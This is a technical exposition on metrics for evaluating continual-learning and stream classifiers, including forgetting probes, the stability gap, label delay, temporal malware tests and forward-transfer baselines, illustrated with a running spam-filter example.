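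The digit experiment of Chaudhry and colleagues suggests how much measured forgetting can depend on the number of classes a network has to choose from. For a network with no protection against forgetting, forgetting was 0.62 when it had to choose among all ten digits, and 0.12 when it was told which pair of digits the image came from and only had to choose between those two.

A more general test is the linear probe, which replaces the output layer with a fresh one:

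1. After update j, the evaluator freezes the network, passes the training items of window j through it and records their features.
2. They train a new linear output layer on those features, using the labels of window j, and score it on the test items of window j.
3. After update T, they do the same again with the latest network and the same items.
4. They subtract the second score from the first.

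*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) calls the result representation forgetting. If P(i,j) is the probe's accuracy on window j with the features from update i, then:

representation forgetting on window j = P(j,j) − P(T,j)

The test takes little compute. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), each training item goes through the frozen network once, and the probe then trains on the stored features. But the test requires the old training data and their labels, which an operator may no longer have.

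Some of the clearest results come from machine unlearning, the deliberate removal of something from a trained network. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares seven methods for removing one class from a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Before removal, a probe identified that class with 98.2% accuracy. Several methods reduced the network's own accuracy on the class to zero, yet a probe could still recover the class well from the features. Even after UNSIR, which badly damaged the network as a whole, the probe was right 54% of the time. Since deliberate removal can leave this much behind, a low score on an old window is weak evidence that ordinary retraining has erased the features.

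A high probe score is also weak evidence of retention without a baseline. The probe learns from labelled examples, so it can score well using features that did not come from earlier training. Smith and colleagues fitted probes to untrained networks and reached 97.2% on pairs of handwritten digits and 84.5% on pairs of clothing types, but only 18.5% on a harder set of photographs with 100 classes. A probe score of 97% on the digits is therefore not evidence of retention. The evaluator should report the score of an untrained network beside that of the trained one.

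The probe is most useful for choosing a repair. If accuracy has dropped a lot but the probe score hasn't, the operator can refit the output layer on a modest sample of old and new items. If both have dropped, the features need retraining. Until the operator makes the repair, users are no better off in either case, because they see only the network's answers.

For a two-class filter, comparing AUC with accuracy is a rougher check that takes less work. If accuracy on an old window has dropped but AUC hasn't, a new alarm threshold may be enough.

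### Old labels that no longer apply

All the measures so far depend on the labels of an old window still being correct. Under real drift, some of those labels become wrong. If window 1 contains newsletters that have since come to count as spam, a filter that learns this will lose accuracy on window 1, and that drop is desirable. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allow the same input to need different answers in two tasks, but they give the learner a task descriptor it can use to distinguish them. A spam filter has no such descriptor, so it can give only one answer.

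In some businesses, most forgetting may be of this kind. Harun and Kanan (2024), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, describe how Grubhub, a food-delivery company, updated its model on new data only. Its customers' preferences changed so quickly that forgetting the old ones was desirable, and the updates cost about 45 times less than daily retraining on the full data. Harun and Kanan add that many other industries can't accept such forgetting because they still need the old knowledge.

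Relabelling can separate outdated answers from real losses. The evaluator has people label the old test items again by today's standards, and then scores the items whose labels have changed apart from the rest. Take the newest-only learner, whose accuracy on window 1 falls from 90 to 68. Suppose that the window has 1,000 test items, and that 100 of them are newsletters that now count as spam. The numbers of correct answers might be:

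| | 900 items with the same label | 100 newsletters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1, old labels | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| After update 5, old labels | 670 | 10 | 680 |
| After update 5, new labels | 670 | 90 | 760 |

The learner has lost 220 correct answers when scored against the old labels. Eighty of these are newsletters that it now correctly classifies as spam. The other 140 are real losses, about 16% of the 900 items whose labels are still correct.

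The frozen learner still classifies 90 of the newsletters as legitimate, so the same exercise lowers its score on window 1 from 90 with the old labels to 82 with the new ones. Its backward drop of 0 therefore partly reflects a failure to adapt. Replay carries a related risk because the stored examples keep their old labels. Unless someone corrects them, each update trains the model on the outdated labels again, which makes the backward drop smaller.

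Relabelling costs money, but a sample is usually enough. If a reviewer checks 50 newly wrong items from window 1 and finds that 20 have outdated labels, about 40% of the newly wrong answers are probably not mistakes. This sample leaves out items where the model's answer still matches an outdated label, so a full check should include some of those too.

Another approach is to wait for old conditions to return. Many streams have seasons, such as the rush of shop e-mails before Christmas, and the returning material arrives with fresh labels. Suppose the final model scores 68 on last December's test set. If it scores 85 on this December's e-mails before training on them, many of the old labels have probably gone out of date. If it scores about 68 again, the loss is more likely to be real. The comparison is loose, because Decembers differ and this year's e-mails may be easier. Still, it measures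 whether the model can handle old kinds of e-mail when they come back, which is what the operator cares about, since forgetting a kind of spam that nobody will ever send again does no harm.

### Collapses between tests

The accuracy matrix has one row per update, but each update consists of many iterations, which are small parameter changes each based on a small batch of examples. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested networks after every iteration and found that accuracy on earlier tasks plunged as soon as training on a new task began, then partly recovered before the task ended. They call this temporary loss the stability gap, and tests at the end of each task had missed it.

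To capture the worst moment, they define minimum accuracy. Let A_n(j) be the accuracy on window j after iteration n. Then:

minimum accuracy = 1/(T−1) × Σ min A_n(j), summed over j = 1 to T−1

The minimum covers all iterations since the model finished training on window j. De Lange and colleagues also combine this figure with accuracy on the newest window, in the same proportions as in final average accuracy:

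worst-case accuracy = 1/T × R(T,T) + (T−1)/T × minimum accuracy

This can never be higher than the final average accuracy.

Another of their measures, windowed forgetting, looks at how suddenly accuracy falls. The "window" here is a run of w consecutive tests and not a period of data:

windowed forgetting on window j = max [A_m(j) − A_n(j)], over all tests m before n within any run of w tests

The evaluator then averages over the data windows. If four tests on window 1 give accuracies of 90, 60, 75 and 88, the backward drop is 2 points, but minimum accuracy is 60 and windowed forgetting with w = 2 is 30. A steady decline through 90, 80, 70 and 60 has the same minimum, but windowed forgetting is 10 with w = 2 and 30 with w = 4. Windowed forgetting therefore picks out sudden collapses when w is small and also picks up gradual losses when w is larger.

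In their main experiments, De Lange and colleagues used replay. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, which arrived in 20 tasks, final average accuracy was 32.9% and the backward drop was 32.3 points. Minimum accuracy was 0.5%, so at some point the network had lost practically everything about each earlier task. How much of this an evaluator sees depends on how often they test:

| Tests every | Minimum accuracy, digits in 5 tasks | Minimum accuracy, photographs in 20 tasks |
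|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 73.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 iterations | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 iterations | 91.3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 iterations | 91.3 | 3.6 |

On the digits, testing every 100 iterations instead of after every iteration misses a further fall of 18 points. Frequent testing takes a lot of computation, so De Lange and colleagues tried smaller test sets. With 1,000 items per task, the results were close to those from the full test sets. With only 100, windowed forgetting on the photographs (w = 100) rose from about 64 to 72 points, because a measure based on extreme values also picks up random noise.

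Their test with rotated digits is closer to a spam filter, since the classes stay the same and only the inputs change. It had three tasks, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per task, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. When inputs change abruptly, the gap can therefore be much deeper than end-of-update scores show.

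De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to how replay works. At the start of an update, the network already fits its stored examples, so they produce almost no corrections. The new data produce large ones, which move the parameters away from values that fit the stored examples. The stored examples begin to counteract this only after the errors on them have grown. On this account, replay protects old knowledge partly by helping the network relearn what it lost earlier in the update. De Lange and colleagues also found the gap in GEM and in several methods that don't use replay.

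Later work found the stability gap in even milder conditions. Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, trained a network on half of a photograph collection and then continued with the whole collection. The data didn't drift, no classes were added, and all the old data remained available. Accuracy still fell from 89% to 74% on a set with ten classes, and from 65% to 38% on one with 100. It took about 3,500 to 4,500 iterations to return reliably to its earlier level. When they withheld the old half, accuracy on the 100 classes fell further, to 20%. Differences between windows therefore make the gap worse but can't fully explain it.

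Kamath and colleagues also checked the models on the straight line between the parameters before and after the update. The error stayed low along the whole line, but ordinary training didn't follow it.

How much the gap matters depends on how the operator runs the updates. Users don't experience the temporary drop in accuracy if the operator trains a copy and puts it into service only when it is finished. They can experience it if the model learns while in use, and De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls part of the data could then cause such a collapse on purpose. Even with a copy, an update may stop before accuracy has recovered. The loss then appears in the matrix as an ordinary backward drop, though longer training might remove it.

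Harun and Kanan object that the measures of De Lange and colleagues compare a model only with its own best performance, which makes it hard to compare methods. The objection applies to windowed forgetting but not to minimum accuracy, which is an absolute level. Harun and Kanan instead divide accuracy on old data at each iteration by the accuracy of a model trained on all the data together, average this ratio over all iterations and updates, and subtract the average from 1. If accuracy on old data averages 60% during the updates and the jointly trained model scores 80%, the result is 0.25. However, averaging can hide a brief collapse, since in an update of 600 iterations, a drop to zero accuracy on old data for six iterations adds only 0.01.

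Harun and Kanan used this measure to test two possible causes in a large image network learning new classes. One was the large initial error from the new classes' randomly initialized output units, and the other was that too much of the network could change. Both contributed, and a method that addressed both made the gap much smaller. New output units can't explain the results of Kamath and colleagues, who added no classes, and they can't affect a spam filter with two fixed classes. For such a filter, the more promising remedy is to limit how much of the network each update can change, although too tight a limit would raise the filter's intransigence.

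## Performance on the next unseen window

However well a spam filter remembers last year's e-mails, its users mostly need it to sort the ones that arrive next week. Next-window performance measures how well it will do so. It is the mean accuracy on each window before the model has trained on any of that window's data:

next-window performance = 1/(T−1) × Σ R(i,i+1), summed over i = 1 to T−1

The scores come from the entries just right of the diagonal in the accuracy matrix:

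| | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 | Next-window performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-only | 80 | 83 | 82 | 84 | 82.25 |
| Replay | 80 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 80.5 |
| Frozen | 80 | 74 | 70 | 66 | 72.5 |

Newest-only ranks first, although its final average accuracy was 6.8 points lower than replay's. Next-window performance doesn't use the entries below the diagonal, so forgetting lowers it only when an old kind of data comes back. Newest-only leads by 1.75 points here, compared with 3.4 points in learning accuracy, because part of what it learns from one window doesn't carry over to the next. On average, it scores 8.5 points lower on the next window than on the one it has just trained on, while replay scores 7 points lower.

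All three learners score 80 on window 2 because they have had the same training up to then. Without that shared score, the averages are 83.0, 80.7 and 70.0. Including it makes the learners look more alike than they are when the stream has only five windows, though it would hardly matter with fifty.

The score can also change when the model has become neither better nor worse. Suppose a filter recognizes 95% of spam and 80% of legitimate mail. Its accuracy is 87.5% on a window that is half spam, but only 83% on a window with 20% spam. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore recommend tracking the two classes separately. They add that a short window may contain no examples of a rare class, which makes the share of that class the model caught 0/0. Some software replaces this with 0 or 1, which looks like a sudden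 collapse or recovery, so it's better to report no value.

### Running averages and fading factors

Measuring performance on the next window comes from test-then-train evaluation of data streams. Prati and de Faria trace the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984 and credit Gama, Bifet and their colleagues with popularizing it in stream learning. In the original form, each window is a single item, so each score is 0 or 1 and only an average is informative.

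The plain running average overstates the current accuracy of a model in decline, although Gama and colleagues called it pessimistic. The frozen learner's running average after window 5 is 72.5, but its accuracy by then is 66.

One remedy is a fading factor α, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of every old score each time a new one arrives. If a_k is the score on test k, then:

faded accuracy after test n = Σ α^(n−k) × a_k / Σ α^(n−k), summed over k = 1 to n

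With α = 0.5, the four scores have weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The frozen learner's faded accuracy is then 69.1, which is closer to its current level. Newest-only has a faded accuracy of 83.1 and replay has 81.1.

For single items, α has to be much closer to 1. Prati and de Faria give two figures to help choose it. The average has a memory of about 1/(1−α) items, and its random error equals that of a plain average over (1+α)/(1−α) items. With α = 0.99, these are 100 and 199 items. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is then about 2.8 points, so a change of two or three points may well be due to chance. With α = 0.999, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, but after a sudden drop in accuracy, the average takes 1,000 items to reflect 63% of the drop.

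A sliding average over the last W items is the main alternative. It excludes older items completely, but the evaluator must store the last W results, and the average jumps when a run of errors drops out of those W items. Both averages suit an operator monitoring a deployed model. The plain mean is usually better for comparing methods over a whole stream because it gives every window the same weight.

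### The current window and the next one

The CLEAR benchmark measures how much accuracy on photographs falls between the window a model has just trained on and the next. Lin and colleagues divided their dated images into buckets of equal size, each covering roughly a year, and prepared labelled sets for ten of them. The 11 classes include computers, buses, baseball and one class for everything else. The objects and fashions in the pictures change over time while the classes stay the same.

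They used each of nine training methods both to train an image network from scratch and to train only a linear classifier on features from a network that had already learned from 700,000 older, unlabelled photographs. In all 18 cases, accuracy was higher on the current bucket than on the next one. The difference was 1.7 to 2.8 points for the networks trained from scratch and 0.5 to 1.2 points for the linear classifiers, so good general features reduced the drop in accuracy on the next bucket.

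These are the results for Learning without Forgetting, the method that keeps a network close to its previous version's answers:

| | Current bucket, held-out | Next bucket, held-out | Next bucket, test-then-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 77.8% | 75.7% | 78.8% |
| Linear classifier on ready-made features | 91.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Only the two held-out columns fairly measure the loss in accuracy between the current and next bucket, which is 2.1 points in the top row (77.8% to 75.7%). The last column uses test-then-train, which also provides more training data, 3,300 images per bucket instead of 2,310. The extra images are probably responsible for most of the rise in next-bucket accuracy from 75.7% to 78.8%. Because this 3.1-point rise is larger than the 2.1-point loss, the model seems to do better on future photographs than on current ones.

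A loss of a point or two per step adds up if nobody updates the model. One of the linear classifiers scored about 90% on its own first bucket and 82% on the last, nine buckets later.

Lin and colleagues also varied which old images the learner keeps when it can store only one bucket's worth. Making new images five times as likely to enter the store raised next-bucket accuracy from 88.8% to 90.4% and average accuracy on earlier buckets from 90.6% to 91.7%. In the running example, newest-only does better on the next window but worse on the old ones. On a slowly changing stream, an operator may be able to improve both.

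### Testing further ahead

Some classifiers stay in service for months or years without an update. For these, the evaluator needs a row of the accuracy matrix, which shows how one model does on window after window. Malware researchers usually summarize such a row with the area under time (AUT), from Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*. If P(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods, then:

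AUT = 1/(N−1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)]/2, summed over k = 1 to N−1

AUT is the area under the line that joins the scores, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. For the frozen learner on windows 2 to 5, AUT is 72.3% and the plain mean is 72.5%. They differ only because AUT gives the first and last windows half the weight of the others.

AUT doesn't show whether a model is decaying, although it is often described as a measure of robustness to decay. If the frozen learner's scores came in reverse order, rising from 66 to 80, AUT would still be 72.3%. A model whose scores stay mediocre can also get a higher AUT than one that starts out excellent and declines.

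The test data matter at least as much as the formula. In their extended version of the work, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the version of Android they were written for.
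3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Breaking the third rule can double a score. The malware detector Drebin, trained on data with 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.39 on test data with 10% malware and 0.80 on test data with 90% malware. It caught about the same share of the malware in both tests, but the second test had fewer harmless apps, so there were fewer false alarms.

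Ordinary cross-validation breaks the first rule because it mixes the dates, so the training data contain relatives of nearly every kind of malware in the test data. Kan and colleagues compared it with a chronological test, using 259,230 Android apps. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month from 2015 to 2018. Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 in cross-validation and an AUT of 0.50 over the 48 months. DeepDrebin had an F1 of 0.84 and an AUT of 0.49.

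| AUT of F1 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Which of the two classifiers scores higher depends on how long the test runs. DeepDrebin is ahead over the first 24 months, by 0.64 to 0.61, but not over all 48. Kan and colleagues found that deep learning was not consistently more robust to change than the older methods over the longer test, although it had appeared to be in the 2018 paper.

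Next-window performance also depends on the starting year. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained five detectors on one year and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. On one dataset, MalScan had a higher AUT than Drebin on the last pair, 2017 and 2018 (0.83 to 0.80). On the three earlier pairs, MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53, while Drebin scored 0.71, 0.75 and 0.63. They call this "temporal luck" and recommend averaging AUT over all the pairs, which gives 0.56 for MalScan and 0.72 for Drebin. With one-year windows, this average is close to next-window performance for a classifier retrained from scratch every year.

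Chow and colleagues warn that the date an evaluator uses determines which apps fall in the next window. Malware authors can falsify an app's creation date, and old malware often reappears years later. The researchers sort apps by the date an app store published them, to imitate a detector that guards the store.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) shows the same decline over a longer period, using 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. One standard detector had an F1 of 91.6% on apps from close to its training period, 40.3% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7% on apps from 2018 onward. Its AUC fell much less, from 98.4% to 82.3% and 84.0% in the two later periods. The detector could still rank malicious apps above harmless ones fairly well, so part of the fall in F1 probably comes from an outdated alarm threshold or a change in the share of malware.

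Updates slow the decline but don't always stop it. In the tests in *MARD* (2026), a detector called CL-Malware, which keeps learning from selected new apps, held an F1 of about 90% from 2017 to 2019 and then fell to 71% in 2021. *Moirae* (2026) reports a steeper fall for the same detector, to an accuracy of 61.5% in 2021, compared with 71.4% in *MARD*. This gap of about ten points suggests that the results depend a lot on the choice of apps and the set-up.

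*Moirae* is a system of cooperating AI agents that runs each app and judges its behavior, without being trained on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, though by 2021 it caught only about 77% of the malware. The stable accuracy may not show that the system avoids drift, because the comparison may break the first TESSERACT rule. If the general-purpose models behind the agents were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test. Testing on apps newer than the models would be fairer.

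When a stream changes little, a model can score well on the next window without being retrained. In *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification*, Velarde, Weichert and colleagues (2025) retrained a model on each block of 10,000 customer-risk cases from a telecommunications company and tested it on the next 2,500. F1 averaged 0.87 over five tests. A model trained only on the first block also averaged 0.87, with a slight decline in the last two tests. A high next-window score is therefore not evidence that the updates are useful. To measure their benefit, the evaluator has to subtract a baseline, such as the score of a model that is never updated.

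### Labels that arrive late

So far, each update has followed its window immediately, but labels can arrive late. A bank may learn of a fraudulent payment only weeks later, when the customer disputes it, and Velarde and colleagues say that recognizing suspicious activity in their field can take months. If labels arrive d windows late, the model in service during window j has trained only on windows up to j−1−d. Its accuracy is R(j−1−d, j), which is d columns to the right of the usual next-window entry in the same row of the matrix.

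The effect on the running example is large. These are the mean accuracies on windows 4 and 5, the only ones for which the matrix has a score at all three delays:

| Label delay | Newest-only | Replay | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 81.0 | 68.0 |
| One window | 75.5 | 75.5 | 68.0 |
| Two windows | 70.5 | 71.0 | 68.0 |

Newest-only is 2 points ahead of replay when labels arrive immediately, level with it when they are one window late, and slightly behind when they are two windows late. Testing with immediate labels may therefore lead an operator whose labels are late to choose the wrong method. The delay also reduces the advantage of updating over keeping the learner frozen, from 15 points to less than 3.

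Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how delayed labels affect accuracy on a stream of Flickr photographs. At each step, the model predicts which part of the world each of 128 new photographs was taken in. It then receives the labels of the photographs from d steps earlier and trains on them, along with stored examples. Accuracy was 20.2% with no delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps, and 11.7% with a delay of 100. About half of the drop came within the first 10 steps of delay, or 1,280 photographs.

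The newest photographs are available before their labels, so a learner could try to use them unlabelled. Csaba and colleagues tried 12 existing methods for doing this. With the same amount of computation, none did better than training only on photographs whose labels had arrived. Their own method, which trains on stored, labelled photographs that resemble the newest unlabelled ones, did better.

When labels arrive late, there may also be more than one prediction to score for each item. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, distinguish the prediction a model makes when an item arrives from a refined prediction, which a newer version of the model makes while the item is still waiting for its label. In their tests of 15 stream classifiers, refined predictions made up for the harm done by the delay on streams with active drift, but gave no benefit on stable ones. For a spam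 filter, the arrival prediction is the right one to score, because the message has already gone to the inbox or the spam folder by the time a refined prediction is made. A bank that can hold a payment for a day may reasonably use the refined prediction.

Some labels never arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes that test-then-train still works, because the evaluator can skip the items without labels. But labels are often not missing at random. A lender finds out whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, and users report spam in their inbox far more often than they mark good messages in the spam folder as legitimate. A filter could therefore send a lot of legitimate mail to the spam folder and still have an excellent score on the labelled items.

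To fill such gaps, Prati and de Faria count each unlabelled item according to the model's own probabilities. If the filter gives an e-mail a 90% probability of being spam, it counts as nine tenths of a spam message and one tenth of a legitimate one until the true label arrives. The estimate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which drift tends to reduce. On real data, the method in some settings recovered the share of positive cases that the model caught, but it only partly corrected the other scores. Having people label a small random sample costs more but doesn't depend on the model's probabilities.

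### Classifiers that only repeat recent labels

A more serious problem is that when neighboring items in a stream tend to have the same label, a classifier can get a high next-window score without learning anything about the inputs. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* with a "blind" classifier that never sees an image and predicts the most common of the last K labels.

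The blind classifier was tested on two large streams. One contains photographs of landmarks in the order they reached Wikimedia Commons, with 10,788 classes. The other is the stream of Flickr photographs that Csaba and colleagues also used, with a little over 700 classes. On the landmarks, the blind classifier worked best with K = 1, which means that it always repeated the last label. It was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On the Flickr stream, it was right 17% of the time with K = 10, compared with 2% for random guessing. It probably beat random guessing because people upload several pictures of the same place in a row.

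Networks can exploit these runs too. To show this, Hammoud and colleagues built a learner called OverAdapt, which keeps its image features fixed and trains only its last layer, always on the most recent images. They compared it with a network that trains on a random selection of everything so far. The scores are for the next batch of images and, at the end of the stream, for held-out images from all periods:

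| | Next batch, landmarks | All periods, landmarks | Next batch, Flickr | All periods, Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Training on a random selection | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

OverAdapt's next-batch accuracy on the landmarks was more than 30 points higher than that of the best published method, but by the end it could recognize almost none of the landmarks it had seen. Next-batch accuracy alone would not have shown this forgetting.

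Hammoud and colleagues propose to leave a gap between training and testing. Their near-future accuracy tests the model after step t on item t+1+S instead of item t+1, and averages the results over the stream. They choose the gap S with the help of the blind classifier:

1. Test the blind classifier with larger and larger gaps, using the best K for each gap.
2. Stop at the smallest gap for which it does no better than random guessing.
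3. Use that gap to test all the real methods.

This gave a gap of 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for the Flickr stream, and the ranking reversed. On the landmarks, the learners that trained on the most recent images lost most of their accuracy, while those that trained on a random selection scored about the same as before and were now well ahead. In another comparison, with ample computing time, the best method on both streams was designed for ordinary continual learning, not for fast adaptation. It reached 38% on the landmarks and 16% on the Flickr stream, and retained old landmarks well. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that good retention helps a model adapt, contrary to the common view that the two trade off.

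The data may drift during the gap. A model can then score badly because the test items are too far in the future, not because it was copying labels. Hammoud and colleagues therefore use the smallest gap that works. In the running example, a gap of one whole window would lower newest-only's average on windows 4 and 5 from 83.0 to 75.5, just as a label delay of one window does.

The two calculations are the same, because testing a model S items after its last training item gives the accuracy that users would get if every label arrived S items late. The longest delay tested by Csaba and colleagues was 100 steps of 128 photographs. That is 12,800 photographs, close to the 16,384 at which the labels in that stream stop repeating. Much of the fall from 20.2% to 11.7% may therefore reflect the loss of recent labels to copy and not, as is usually assumed, a change in what the photographs look like.

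Whether label correlation is a problem depends on how soon the true labels arrive. A run of identical labels is a real feature of the stream, although Hammoud and colleagues call such correlations spurious. If the labels arrive within seconds, a classifier that exploits these runs serves its users better. If they take a week, the classifier can't exploit the runs, and a test with immediate labels overstates its accuracy. An operator who knows the usual delay can use it as the gap. For a public benchmark with no particular use in mind, the blind classifier is a sensible guide.

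The danger is greatest when the model updates often. If it updates once per window of 3,300 images, a correlation that extends 256 images ahead can affect at most the first 8% of the next window. If it updates after every batch of 64 images, as in the landmark tests, the correlation affects every score.

### Comparison with the last label

Researchers in stream learning had met the same problem ten years earlier and found a different remedy. In *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them*, Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) showed that a naive classifier that used only the order of the data beat many leading methods on real streams. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, call the classifier that always repeats the last label "Persistent" and use it as a baseline. If p is the accuracy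 of the method and p_per is that of the Persistent classifier on the same stream, then:

kappa-temporal = (p − p_per) / (1 − p_per)

A value of 1 means the method is always right, 0 means it does no better than repeating the last label, and a negative value means it does worse.

Older baselines don't account for how often labels repeat. Suppose that 60% of the items in a stream belong to class A and 40% to class B, and that each label is the same as the previous one 85% of the time. A classifier with 80% accuracy beats one that always answers A, which scores 60%. It also does well on the ordinary kappa statistic, which compares it with its own predictions in random order. If it predicts A 60% of the time, the shuffled predictions would be right 52% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.58. But kappa-temporal is (0.80 − 0.85)/0.15 = −0.33, because the classifier is less accurate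 than repeating the previous label.

Žliobaitė and colleagues expect runs of the same label mainly in data from sensors, cameras and electricity meters, and less where each item comes from a different person, such as website visits. Where the runs are real and labels arrive promptly, they suggest giving the classifier the last few labels as extra inputs. The classifier can then combine these labels with its other inputs instead of benefiting from the runs by accident.

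Kappa-temporal takes little compute and needs no gap, so drift can't distort it the way it distorts near-future accuracy. But it always ranks the methods on a stream in the same order as accuracy does, because they all share the same p_per. On the landmark stream, p_per is 50%, so OverAdapt gets (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64 and the network that trained on a random selection gets −0.32. OverAdapt still looks excellent by this measure because it does more than repeat the last label. It can use the image to choose among the few landmarks that have appeared recently, which is much easier than choosing among all 10,788.

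An evaluator can use the Persistent classifier as a quick check on any stream. If it scores far above chance, the evaluator should test the methods with a gap before ranking them by how well they adapt.

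## Forward transfer and the choice of baseline

A classifier can also get a high next-window score because the next window is easy. Forward transfer is the part of the score that comes from training on earlier windows. To isolate it, the evaluator needs a baseline, such as the score of a model without that training. Researchers use several baselines, and some papers report forward transfer without one.

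*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows how much the difficulty of a task can change over time. It uses Yearbook, a collection of American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013, in which the classifier has to tell male from female students. When the image features were plotted by decade, the two classes formed separate clusters for 1955 to 1964 but overlapped more and more afterwards, perhaps because the students' looks became more varied. Around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% on its training period and 77% on the following years.

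The 22-point drop overstates the failure to transfer. The 77% was about 90% of what the same method achieved after training on those later years, so even an up-to-date model must have scored only about 86%. Roughly 13 of the 22 points therefore come from harder portraits, and the other 9 from the model being out of date.

### Six measures and the questions they answer

| Measure | Formula | Question |
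|---|---|---|
| Gain over an untrained model | mean of R(i,i+1) − b(i+1) | How much better than guessing is the model on the next window? |
| Gain over a frozen model | mean of R(i,i+1) − R(1,i+1) | How much did the updates after the first one help? |
| Mean above the diagonal | mean of R(i,j) over all i < j | How accurate is the model on future windows, near and far? |
| Gain after training | mean of R(j,j) − S(j) | Does earlier training raise the accuracy the model reaches on a new window? |
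| Gain in learning speed | mean of [A(j) − A₀(j)] / [1 − A₀(j)] | Does earlier training help the model learn a new window faster? |
| Few-shot probe | mean of P(i,i+1) | Are the model's features useful for the next window? |

Here b(j) is an untrained model's accuracy on window j, and S(j) is the accuracy on window j of a model trained on that window alone. A(j) is the learner's average accuracy during its training on window j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and A₀(j) is the same average for a model that starts from scratch. P(i,j) is the accuracy on window j of a new output layer that uses the features from update i and is trained on a few examples from window j.

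Assuming an untrained model scores 50%, the accuracy matrices are enough to calculate the first three measures for the running example. Calculating the gain after training also requires S(j), which is set to 90 for every window here.

| | Newest-only | Replay | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over an untrained model | 32.25 | 30.5 | 22.5 |
| Gain over a frozen model | 9.75 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Mean above the diagonal | 76.1 | 75.5 | 70.2 |
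| Gain after training | 1.0 | −3.25 | −17.5 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato originally defined forward transfer (FWT) as the gain over an untrained model. This corrects for guessing but not for difficulty, because when two classes are equally common, an untrained model scores about 50% on easy and hard windows alike. On Yearbook, this measure would still fall in the later decades.

A frozen baseline partly corrects for the difficulty of each window, since a hard window usually lowers both scores. For newest-only, the four differences are 0, 9, 12 and 18. They grow mainly because the frozen model gets older, so a longer stream gives a higher score even if the updates are no better. This measure is therefore a fair way to compare methods only over the same windows.

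*FreeMOCA* reports the mean accuracy above the diagonal, as Lin and colleagues do for CLEAR. The paper describes forward transfer as the improvement that earlier learning brings on future tasks, but its formula subtracts no baseline, so it measures accuracy rather than improvement. All six methods scored between 0.88 and 0.92 on Windows malware grouped by month and Android malware grouped by year. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If only 10% of the test apps were malware, the share that Kan and colleagues consider realistic for Android, a model that labelled every app benign would score 0.90.

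This mean also makes learners look more alike. In the running example, four of the ten entries come from the first row, which is the same for all three learners. Newest-only leads replay by 0.6 points on this mean, compared with 1.75 points on next-window performance.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measure forward transfer as the gain after training. They trained robot arms on tasks such as stacking objects and folding clothes, and scored each task from 0 to 100. On five one-armed tasks, training on only the newest task gave a forward transfer of +11.6 and a BWT of −81.0. With replay, the figures were +11.4 and +1.5. The robot therefore learned new tasks about as well without replay, even though it forgot almost everything it had learned before.

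Almost all of the +11.6 comes from a single task. The baseline robot, trained on one task at a time, scored 52 on that task and at least 85 on every other. On two of the other tasks in the average, the baseline was so close to 100 that there was almost nothing to gain, and on the last one the score equaled the baseline. A robot trained on all five tasks together scored 92 on the task where the baseline scored 52, so the 52 may partly reflect an unlucky run. Evaluators who use this measure should repeat the baseline training several times, because any error in S(j) directly affects the result.

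*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) measures forward transfer by learning speed. A simulated robot arm learns 20 tasks in a row, and the paper compares its average success rate while it trains on each task with that of an arm that learns only that task. If the averages are 70% and 60%, forward transfer is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25. For a classifier, this measure matters most when labels are expensive, because a model that learns faster needs fewer of them.

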